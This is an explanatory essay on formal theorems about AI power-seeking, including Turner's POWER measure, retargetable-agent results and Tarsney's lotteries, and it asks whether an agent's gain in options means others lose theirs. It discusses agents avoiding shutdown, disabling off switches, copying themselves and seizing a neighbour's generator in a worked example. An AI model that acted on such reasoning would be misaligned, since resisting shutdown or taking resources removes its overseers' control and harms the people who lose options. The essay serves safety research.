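# Absolute and relative power in formal accounts of AI power-seeking

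## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In AI safety research, an artificial agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers call an agent's behaviour *power-seeking* when it gains or keeps things that would serve many different goals. The usual examples are money, computing hardware, information and the agent's own continued operation. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power. Most of these theorems describe a single agent in its environment, with its power defined by the options open to it or by the value it could attain. But the worry that prompted them is that powerful AI systems will leave people with less control over their own future. The question is whether anyone else loses options when an agent gains them.

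In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known result, that in many environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of its own options open. Extrapolating from the proof, they conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around, but conceded that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why such agents tend to disempower others.

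### Growth, relative decline and seizure

Ana and Ben farm neighbouring plots along a stream, and each can water ten fields. By the next summer Ana can water fifteen. Perhaps both bought tanks that collect rain from their own barn roofs. Perhaps only Ana bought one. Or perhaps she dammed the stream, so that water that used to reach five of Ben's fields now goes to hers.

| What happened | Ana's fields | Ben's fields | Ben's share | Outcome |
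|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 50% | |
| Both bought tanks | 15 | 15 | 50% | Growth |
| Only Ana bought a tank | 15 | 10 | 40% | Growth, with relative decline for Ben |
| Ana dammed the stream | 15 | 5 | 25% | Seizure |

Ana can water fifteen fields with either the tank or the dam. That number is her *own power*, an absolute measure of what she can do, regardless of what anyone else can do, so it doesn't show which one she used. *Growth* is a gain in own power that leaves other agents' own power no lower, and *seizure* is a gain in own power obtained by lowering someone else's. *Relative power* compares agents, as a share, a ratio or a rank. On that measure, Ben declines when Ana alone buys a tank, although he can still water every field he could before.

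Falling behind Ana may not harm Ben, but it does when an outcome depends on who has more. If a third plot comes up for auction, the larger harvest wins it. Ben had an even chance of winning while the farms were equal and has none now, even though Ana never touched his water. Much therefore depends on whether the things agents want are *rivalrous*, meaning that one agent's having more leaves less for the others. Stream water is rivalrous in a dry summer, but rain collected from two separate roofs is not.

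Ana might also build the dam with a gate and leave the gate open. Ben then waters ten fields as before, but she could cut him off at any time. She has gained *power over* him, which is the ability to change what he can do, even though she hasn't used it yet. *Disempowerment* is a fall in an agent's own power relative to a stated baseline, whether or not anyone intended it. If fertiliser from Ana's land fouls the stream below, Ben is disempowered, but Ana has seized nothing and gains nothing from his loss. Whether an agent counts as disempowered can depend on the baseline. If Ana fences off a meadow that nobody owned, Ben has as much power as he had last year, but less than he would have had if she had done nothing.

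### From useful means to human disempowerment

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", including tendencies to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of the thesis: attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

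The thesis does not specify where the resources come from. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says that systems will explore for new resources, find better ways to use solar or fusion energy, and get more out of what they already have. Where others hold resources, systems will also have a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Omohundro also notes that getting to a resource first keeps others from using it, as in the example of Ana's meadow. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) attributes the link between wanting resources and hurting people to indifference, since by default a system does not care whom it harms in getting what it needs. Indifference removes one reason against theft, but theft may still take more effort than trade or invention, depending on what the others own and how well they can defend it.

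Bostrom's main example of large-scale acquisition is also closer to growth. A superintelligence without serious rivals sends self-replicating probes to colonise a universe that Bostrom assumes to be empty of intelligent life. Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not find such expansion worthwhile. People enter the argument directly only in the conclusion, which says that an agent would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself, that human beings might be threats, and that they certainly consist of matter it could use. These are additional premises about how people relate to the agent's plans.

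Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the fullest version of the argument, in six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity; and (6) that is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5%,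 and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The step at issue here is from (4) to (5), where AI systems' power-seeking leads to people losing power.

How large that step is depends on the wording. In Carlsmith's abstract the systems seek "power over humans", so the premise already includes other people and only the scale remains to be shown. In the body of the report the systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, which they might do partly by growth. Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting such behaviour also concerns the agent alone, because the more options it has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. In practice, though, an agent's own power can be hard to separate from its effect on other people's power. One of Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking is a system that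 makes backup copies of itself. The copies use very little that anybody needs, but they may take away the operators' ability to switch the system off.

So growth alone does not establish the argument's conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a related gap. Even if power would help with many goals and agents will actually pursue it, the argument needs the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with many of Thorstad's own goals, and earning a salary would satisfy the first two claims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught.

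### One agent and its environment

Most of the single-agent theorems use a model called a *Markov decision process*. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "the stream is high and the tank is empty". An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as opening a gate. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if the tank is half full, it makes no difference how it got that way. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "water whenever the soil is dry".

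The agent's goal enters as a *reward function*, which attaches a number to each state. Let a season with green fields count 1 and a season with brown fields count 0. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ at one half, a green season next year is worth half as much as one now, and a green season the year after is worth a quarter. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can reach from it:

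V\*(s) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

If Ana can keep her fields green forever, her optimal value with γ = ½ is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If she were more patient, with γ = 0.9, it would be 10. If the land is permanently dead, her optimal value is 0 for either value of γ.

Optimal value depends on a particular goal, so to measure power, researchers ask how well the agent could do under many possible goals. Suppose nobody knows what Ana will want to grow, and treat the worth of each crop to her as an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A field that can only grow wheat is then worth ½ on average. A field that can grow either wheat or barley is worth ⅔, because she will plant whichever crop she values more, and the larger of two such numbers averages ⅔. The second option therefore adds value even before anyone knows her goal. Turner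 and colleagues base their measure, written POWER, on an average of this kind.

Ben has no goals or plans in this calculation. If he shuts the gate every day at noon, that habit is included in the probabilities of the next state, just as the weather is.

### Several agents with goals of their own

Once Ben can react to what Ana does, the situation is a *game*, in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players do. A *best response* is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' policies. If Ben draws water at dawn and the stream cannot serve both farms at once, Ana's best response is to draw hers at dusk. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody can gain by changing alone. Ben drawing at dawn and Ana at dusk is an equilibrium. If neither minds the hour, Ana drawing at dawn and Ben at dusk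 is also an equilibrium.

An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than they could be. Two farmers who each pump as fast as they can from a shrinking pond can be in equilibrium if neither would gain by slowing down alone, even though both would be better off if both slowed. Ana's power also no longer has a single value, because it depends on what Ben does. She may be able to water fifteen fields if he keeps to his habits, but only eight if he responds to her dam by breaching it. Anyone who measures power in a game therefore has to decide what the other players will do.

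Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a *constant-sum* game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, as when Ana and Ben divide a fixed quantity of water and each cares only about their own share. In a *common-payoff* game, every player receives the same payoff, as when the two jointly own a farm and split the harvest equally. *General-sum* games follow neither pattern, as when each farmer sells a separate harvest and would like more water, but both lose if the stream runs dry.

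When agents have opposed payoffs, one can benefit from controlling things it has no use for. Carlsmith describes an experiment at OpenAI in which simulated hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and simulated seekers earned it for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock away ramps. The ramps were of no obvious direct use to the hiders, but locking them away kept the seekers from using them to get past the hiders' defences.

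### What "absolute" and "relative" refer to

The phrase *absolute power* has two meanings in this literature. It can mean power measured without reference to anyone else, so even a farmer with one watered field has some. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses it to mean the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. *Total control* is a less ambiguous name for this extreme. The paper also calls a ranking of options "absolutely instrumentally convergent" if an agent with randomly generated goals picks the higher-ranked option with probability 1. This term describes how reliably agents choose an option, regardless of how much power it brings them.

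The term "relative" can also mislead. When Turner and colleagues call power-seeking relative, they are comparing two actions open to the same agent, not two agents. For example, one action might keep the agent alive with some options, while the other leads to its death and leaves it with none.

Even total control need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each of them has total control at the same time. Their meekness matters more than their shared taste. If they all insisted on mushrooms and green peppers, each would still get the pizza they wanted, but none could get anchovies. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, because each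 can then get the outcome they want only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal to formal work.

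## What the single-agent theorems prove, and where other agents appear in them

Turner and colleagues turn the average of an agent's optimal value over many possible goals into a precise measure of its own power. For a state s, a discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions, they define:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions R, weighted by their probability. V\*(s) is the highest expected total for one particular R, so the agent knows its goal when it acts, although the person measuring its power does not. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent's future actions can't change it. From the next step on, rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor (1 − γ)/γ divides the remaining total by that sum to give an average. This keeps POWER between 0 and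 1 whenever the rewards are in that range, and prevents the totals from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Three fields on Ana's farm have the same structure as the paper's running example. The thistle field can only grow thistles. The wheat field has wheat now, and each year Ana can sow wheat again or switch to potatoes, but soil disease forces her back to wheat the year after potatoes. The barley field has barley now, and she can sow barley or oats there in any year. If each crop's worth is again an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thistle field has a POWER of ½ and the barley field ⅔, like the one-crop and two-crop fields earlier. The wheat field's POWER is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is ½. It falls towards 0.58 as Ana grows more patient, because even if she prefers potatoes, she can grow them only every other year.

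POWER assumes the agent can find the best policy for any goal. By that standard, anyone entering a lottery has the power to win it, because some choice of ticket wins. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version limited to the policies the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action out of ten to the power of ten billion. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n end states is worth n/(n + 1) on average. An agent that acts blindly has power ½, one that can find three of the end states has ¾, and one that can find all five has ⅚. The agent's power grows as it learns how to reach more end states, even though the environment doesn't change.

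### Comparing sets of options

Working out the best policy for every possible goal is infeasible in all but tiny environments, so Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do without mentioning goals. A *visit distribution* lists the expected number of times a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. For the wheat field with γ = ½, sowing wheat for ever gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 visits to wheat and none to potatoes, while alternating gives 4/3 visits to wheat and 2/3 to potatoes. A policy's value for a particular goal is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore fully describes the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

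In the barley field Ana can stay with barley (2 visits and 0), alternate (4/3 and 2/3), or move to oats next year and stay there (1 and 1). If we relabel wheat as barley and potatoes as oats, both entries on the wheat field's list also appear on the barley field's list. Turner and colleagues say that the barley field's options *contain a copy* of the wheat field's. The barley field's options also include the move to oats for good. Alternating between barley and oats is never the single best policy, because an agent that prefers one of the two crops does better by sticking with it. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and leave them out when they can.

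The proof uses the copied plan to show that if a goal makes the wheat field worth more to Ana than the barley field, swapping the rewards of wheat and barley, and those of potatoes and oats, reverses the order. After the swap, the barley field is worth at least what the wheat field was worth before, because she can follow the copied plan there. The wheat field is now worth no more than the barley field was. Every goal that favours the wheat field therefore has a partner that favours the barley field, and no two goals share a partner, so goals that favour the wheat field cannot be in the majority.

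This is also what "most" reward functions means in the theorems. Turner and colleagues take the values that a reward function assigns to states and rearrange them among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting collection of reward functions an *orbit*. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse, so "most" can mean exactly half. But if the larger set has a useful option left over after the copying, the reverse cannot also hold for most reward functions, because in at least some orbits more members satisfy the statement than its reverse. The same counting works for orbits of probability distributions over goals, so a claim about POWER can hold for most distributions.

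The count gives every ordering equal weight, but Turner and colleagues point out that AI designers don't pick orderings at random, since they usually try to write a good reward function. The share of orderings in the orbit that favor power-seeking is therefore not the probability that a system somebody builds will seek power.

### What the larger set wins

The first of two main results is that a state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions, at any discount factor, if its options contain a copy of the other's, ignoring dominated options. The barley field therefore has at least as much POWER as the wheat field for most distributions, however patient Ana is.

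The other result concerns actions. Turner explained it on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021 with the example of a trip to the shops. You can ring a friend to ask for a lift, or ring to say that you never want to see them again. After asking, you could still do everything you can do after the insult, and you might get a lift as well. When the options available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, the action that leaves more options is optimal for most reward functions, and for most distributions over reward functions it also leads to at least as much POWER. The optimality claim requires that the agent have no other route to either set of options, and the POWER claim requires that it be unable to return to the choice after taking the action that leaves fewer options.

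Requiring an exact copy is demanding, but the condition is much easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. All that matters then is where the agent ends up, which may be a single state it stays in or a cycle of states it repeats. Such an agent tends to choose the option that leads to the larger set of possible endings. Shutdown is normally a single ending from which the agent can reach no other, while carrying on usually leads to many, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, letting the nearest ghost catch you leads to one "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of endings open.

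These counts depend on how the modeller divides up the endings. Filan asked what would happen if every game of Pac-Man finished with the same blank "game over" screen, and Turner answered that a long-run agent then need not have any tendency to stay alive. The counts also depend on what the rewards attach to. Turner said that if goals can range over complete histories of actions and observations, as many goals favour going left as going right in every situation, at least in environments without chance.

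More POWER also doesn't always make an action the more likely choice. Turner gives the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could add that spot with a moment's work on the teleporter. The upgrade would give them more power, but for nearly every destination it would waste time. The same thing happens in a small environment in the paper. One route leads to a POWER of ¾ and the other to ⅔, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

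### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Most of the later theorems build on this model, as Thorstad notes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally and required only that a change in its settings can redirect it. Suppose that Pac-Man can end with death, an apple or a cherry, and that the agent assigns them the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders. In each of those two, swapping death's value with either fruit's sends the agent to a fruit, and the four swaps produce four different orders. So twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n such changes, and no two changes produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger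 set. This gives the tendency a minimum size, whereas the earlier theorems established only a majority.

The argument also covers an agent that picks its outcome at random, but not one that chooses death whatever its settings. It may also not apply to weak learning methods. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can send it anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods become more capable, they become easier to redirect and the tendency to seek power grows.

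Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider which goals an agent might have after training. Training rules out goals that would have made the agent behave differently during training, but it leaves many others. An agent that learned to fetch a coin from the end of each level of a game may want the coin, or may just want to reach the end. The agent may then face a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it met in training. Rewards in these new states did not affect its training, so any reshuffling of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

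Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can return to again and again. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if it is patient enough, it now does better by carrying on. With n such states there are n such swaps, so at least n times as many goals favour carrying on as favour shutdown. The share that favours carrying on is therefore at least n/(n + 1), or 90% when n is nine. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent does learn a goal, that training picks it at random from all those that fit, and that no reward is negative. The result depends heavily on random selection, because if training favoured goals on which the agent lets people switch it off, the share would be a poor guide to what the agent would do.

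### Power as a set of lotteries

In all these theorems, the agent receives rewards step by step in a particular kind of environment. Tarsney sets up the problem more generally, with a *decision tree*. The agent chooses the branch at some points in the tree, chance determines it at others, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a *lottery*. One of Ana's plans might give her a 70% chance of a full harvest, a 20% chance of half a harvest and a 10% chance of none. An agent's power at a point in the tree is the set of lotteries it can still choose from.

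The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function drawn at random. Tarsney puts three conditions on the draw. Reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes does not change how likely a function is, every region of utility functions has positive probability, and the probability of drawing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is 0. A ranking of one position as more powerful than another is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney then compares four ways to define when one position gives more power than another.

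| Relation | The more powerful position's set of lotteries … | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains all the other position's lotteries and some more | Strict |
| Interiority | contains all the other position's lotteries, with none of them on its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | meets the test for inclusion once the other position's outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | meets the test for interiority once the other position's outcomes swap labels | Strict |

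The proofs are easiest to picture with three outcomes. Each outcome is a corner of a triangle, and each lottery is a point in the triangle, nearer to the outcomes it makes more likely. When one set of lotteries contains another, an agent with the larger set never does worse, because it can copy anything it could have done with the smaller one. The agent can also mix its plans at random, so the smaller set has no dents or holes, and a straight line can separate it from any lottery that only the larger set contains. Some utility function increases across that line toward the extra lottery, and an agent with that function strictly prefers the extra lottery to everything in the smaller set. So do agents with similar enough utility functions, and together these agents have positive probability. All other agents are indifferent between the two sets and in effect toss a coin. Agents therefore choose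 the larger set more than half the time, but not always.

If the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger one, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers the larger set. The best lottery in the smaller set has space on every side within the larger set, so the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving the larger set. Because its preference is strict, the agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain the more powerful position.

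Survival and information usually count as more power in this sense. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore what it learned. Such learning need not take anything from anyone else, so an agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without others losing any. But Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, in which case neither inclusion nor interiority holds.

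Swapping outcome labels allows more comparisons but gives weaker conclusions. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (½, ⅓, ⅙). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels, the lottery for going up becomes the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, the others go down, and a random agent is equally likely to do either. Permuted interiority rules out such ties because it requires the larger set to extend beyond the relabelled copy on every side.

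### When power cannot be ranked

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions if a random agent must always be at least as likely to choose the position with more power. Take a choice between two branches, with ten possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally does best by ruling out the one it hates, which gives it an expected utility of 1, against 11/12 on the second branch. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 on the first branch and 3/12 on the second. Tarsney's conditions allow both kinds of agent, and the distribution they are drawn from can make either kind overwhelmingly likely. Which branch gives "more power" therefore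 depends on what sort of goals the agents have.

For an agent that could get total control, this gap matters much less. Total control makes every possible lottery available, so it ranks above any other position by inclusion. No expected-utility maximiser prefers anything to it, and some will give up a great deal to get it. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the set of lotteries, which makes near-total control almost as attractive. Tarsney argues that power-seeking is a useful prediction if future AI systems have a good chance of getting that far, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up too much to try. The prediction may be of little use in a world of many strong agents, where none can get close to total control and trying would mean giving up a quiet life. Even where the prediction holds, it is about what the agent wants for itself, and the pizza order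 showed that one person can have total control without anyone else losing theirs.

### Build or take

None of these models represents what another agent could do. The ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the environment, and the friend with the car matters only as a lift to the shops. Krakovna and Kramar make shutdown an action that the agent itself takes, so the operator who might switch it off doesn't appear. In Tarsney's trees, other people's dispositions help determine which outcomes the agent's plans can bring about. Such models can include Ben's habit of shutting the gate at noon, but not his other options.

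Suppose a machine running a workshop needs more electricity, and its human neighbour owns a generator. The machine can *build* its own generator and make one of three products forever, or *take* the neighbour's and make one of four different products forever. These seven products are the end states. Only they carry reward, and each one's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The neighbour can use the generator to heat the house, pump water or mill flour, but without it can only heat the house with wood.

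| Choice | Machine's end states | Machine's POWER | Neighbour's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Take | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Build a better generator | 5 | 0.83 | 3 |

The best of n such options averages n/(n + 1), so the machine's POWER is ¾ after building, which allows three products, and ⅘ after taking, which allows four. Each of the seven products is equally likely to be the one it values most, so taking is optimal for 4/7 of reward functions. Turner and colleagues' theorem covers this pattern because the options available after taking contain a copy of those available after building, with one left over. Tarsney's relations also favour taking, but only by permuted inclusion, which by itself guarantees just that a random agent is at least as likely to take as to build.

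The last column does not affect any of these results. If we measured the neighbour's power with the same formula, giving the neighbour random goals too, it would be 0.75 after the machine builds and 0.50 after it takes. The machine gains 0.05 by taking instead of building, and the neighbour loses 0.25. But the machine's figures would be the same whether the neighbour had a hundred options left after the machine takes the generator or none. The theorem correctly identifies the choice that most goals favour, but it does not show that this choice is a seizure.

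The neighbour can affect the result only by changing the machine's own prospects. Suppose the neighbour locks the generator, and the machine ends up switched off if it fails to break the lock. Being switched off is a single end state, worth ½ on average. If the machine succeeds with probability q, its expected POWER after trying to take the generator is 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.75 from building only when q is above 5/6. A padlock, a guard dog and a determined owner have the same effect in this calculation if they make the machine fail equally often.

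Now suppose that the machine could build a better generator that lets it make five products. Building then gives it a POWER of ⅚ and is optimal for 5/9 of reward functions. The machine builds because that opens five end states, while seizure opens four. Building also leaves the neighbour with all three options, but this has no effect on the result. The same theorem therefore favours seizure in one version of the workshop and building in the other.

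The reversal also depends on the machine needing only one generator. If a second one let it make more of whatever it valued, it would have a reason to take the neighbour's even after building its own. So Turner and colleagues' conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense needs a premise their theorems don't prove, either that taking resources usually opens more options than building them, or that an agent still gains by taking others' resources after building its own.

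## Does gaining options imply that others lose them?

Turner and colleagues arrive at their conjecture by way of shutdown. They imagine designers who plan to deactivate an agent if it misbehaves, and conclude that an agent maximising its long-run average reward would generally stop them if it physically could. From there they extrapolate to agents that accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In steps, the inference is:

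1. For most goals, an optimal agent avoids shutdown and keeps its options open.
2. An agent that keeps its options open will accumulate resources.
3. When an agent accumulates resources, other agents can do less than they could before.
4. So for most goals, an optimal agent reduces what other agents can do.

The theorems establish step 1 for environments that meet their conditions. Step 2 is an extrapolation, though a plausible one for resources such as money that serve many goals. Step 3 assumes that the agent gains resources by taking them from others, which the theorems don't establish. The same theorem favoured taking the neighbour's generator in one version of the workshop example and building a better generator in another.

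One kind of loss doesn't depend on step 2 or step 3. If an agent disables its off switch, its designers can no longer turn it off, however few resources it uses. But step 1 is only the claim that the agent avoids shutdown, which it could also do by being so useful that nobody wants to press the switch. In that case, the designers could still turn it off.

### From keeping options open to taking resources

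Thorstad doubts that the theorems establish even step 2. Thorstad used the bank example to distinguish pursuing power (*goal pursuit*) from pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently (*catastrophic goal pursuit*). *Goal realisation*, the claim that having power would raise the chance of achieving many different goals, is weaker than either. It doesn't imply even goal pursuit, because an agent with several goals may turn down something that helps with one and damages another.

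Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*. Their results on shutdown support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist attempts to turn it off. That is a good reply to the proposal to simply turn such an agent off, but it assumes that agents will have such goals, which the argument was supposed to show.

Someone might reply that seeking POWER is harmful in itself. Thorstad answers that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent might want to be well placed to save the whales. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the worry was that agents would harm people as a means to their goals. An agent trying to save whales might still take away people's fishing boats if that worked better than, say, buying them.

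A more direct argument for step 2 is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. More resources let it do more, and people who lack them are less able to get in its way. Thorstad borrows an objection from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, that disempowering people might close options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues similarly note that their results suggest a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because that would reduce its options. Likewise, an agent that leaves people alone can still trade with them or disempower them later.

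The comparison with the vase is imperfect because people who keep their power might use it against the agent. The robot risks nothing by waiting, since a vase will never turn it off. The objection also applies mainly to getting rid of people altogether. Ana still has a neighbour after she dams the stream, so she gives up few options by taking his water.

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assigning a random value to every way the world could turn out, then working out what an agent with those desires would choose. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of choices, it is more likely to choose acts that leave it more choices later, but Gallow argues that this is different from being more likely to seek power or resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped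 to gather resources.

None of this makes harm unlikely. In Gallow's model, an agent that chooses once among three acts has at least a 25% chance of picking any given act, and one might disempower everybody. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

Thorstad also objects that designers could replace the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, which most goals would then favour by the same counting, and that counting rearranged goals is weak evidence about an agent that learned its goals in training.

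### What the others might lose

In step 3, the claim that others "can do less" could mean several things. Political theorists distinguish power over others from *power to*, a person's own ability to do things. The theorems measure *power to*. According to Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, the philosopher Peter Morriss also treats power purely as an ability. Morriss holds that power is never constant-sum, though occasionally one person can gain it only when another loses it. Read complains that defining power this way hardly raises the question of whether one person's gain requires another's loss, and that the question becomes serious only when we ask how one person's power over others affects what those others have the power to do.

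The political scientist Robert Dahl defined "power over" in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. B need not be worse off; a good teacher has this kind of power over a pupil. But researchers applying such definitions had to decide what B would otherwise have done. According to Read, nearly all of them assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests, so they looked for power in conflicts that somebody lost. This turned a neutral definition into one on which power always makes somebody worse off. A formal model can go wrong in the same way if it includes only games that somebody has to lose.

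The international relations scholar David Baldwin pointed out that two parties can gain power over each other at the same time. If Ana starts selling Ben seed and Ben starts repairing her pumps, each can influence the other by threatening to stop.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that most discussion of AI takeover tries to show that AI systems could seize vast power, and neglects whether people would lose theirs as a result. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss:

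- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the power to build a good life, for example to get food and shelter or to form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People can suffer one of these without the others. While Ana leaves the gate in her dam open, Ben is not incapacitated, but she dominates him if she has no right to control his water. AI systems could also decide how society develops while people live comfortably but have no say in it.

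Bales says much of the discussion of takeover centres on disenfranchisement, which is the closest of the three to the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument. Proving step 4 would not establish disenfranchisement, because other agents might lose a few options out of thousands and still run their own lives and governments. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

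### Whether power is zero-sum by definition

The quickest way to establish step 3 would be to make it true by definition. Bales describes an argument of this kind, which says that power has a "dual nature" because whenever one party gains it, another loses it. Political theorists call power *zero-sum* if every gain comes with an equal loss for someone else, and *variable-sum* if everyone can gain or lose together.

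Read finds both ideas in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. *Elements of Law* describes power as the excess of one person's power over another's. Ana's power is then the number of fields she can water minus the number Ben can, and his is the reverse, so the two always add up to zero. If only Ana buys a tank, her power rises from 0 to +5 and Ben's falls from 0 to −5, though he can still water ten fields. *Leviathan* instead defines a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good. By that definition, the tank increases Ana's power without reducing Ben's.

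The dual-nature argument is sound for relative power but fails for own power, and we can't use it to infer claims about one from claims about the other. Hobbes's conclusion that people in a state of nature gain power at each other's expense depends on premises about the world that may not hold everywhere, such as scarcity and the lack of enforceable law.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the fullest variable-sum theory, in reply to C. Wright Mills's claim that a small elite was gathering power in the United States. Parsons compared power to money in a bank. Depositors entrust their savings to the bank, which lends them out and expands the economy. Citizens likewise entrust authority to a government, which can then do things that none of them could do alone. Parsons treated a fixed total of power, where one person's gain is another's loss, as a special case that occurs when nobody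 creates new power in this way.

Read objects that Parsons explains how power grows for the system as a whole but never how that growth reaches individuals. The sociologist Michael Mann applied the theory to the first states, around 3000 BC. In his speculative account, these states created enormous new collective power, while most of their inhabitants were trapped and worse off. Some people can therefore seize power from others even when power is variable-sum. If Ana and Ben can each water ten fields, and Ana builds a dam that lets her water twenty but leaves Ben with water for only five, the total rises from twenty to twenty-five even though Ben can water half as many fields as before.

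### When nobody gives way

Tarsney offers a better defence of step 3. The friends ordering pizza could all have total control only because each would have deferred to the others. Once they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one friend can get the topping they want only if the others can't block it. An agent that seeks power would therefore also seek, at least to some extent, to disempower others.

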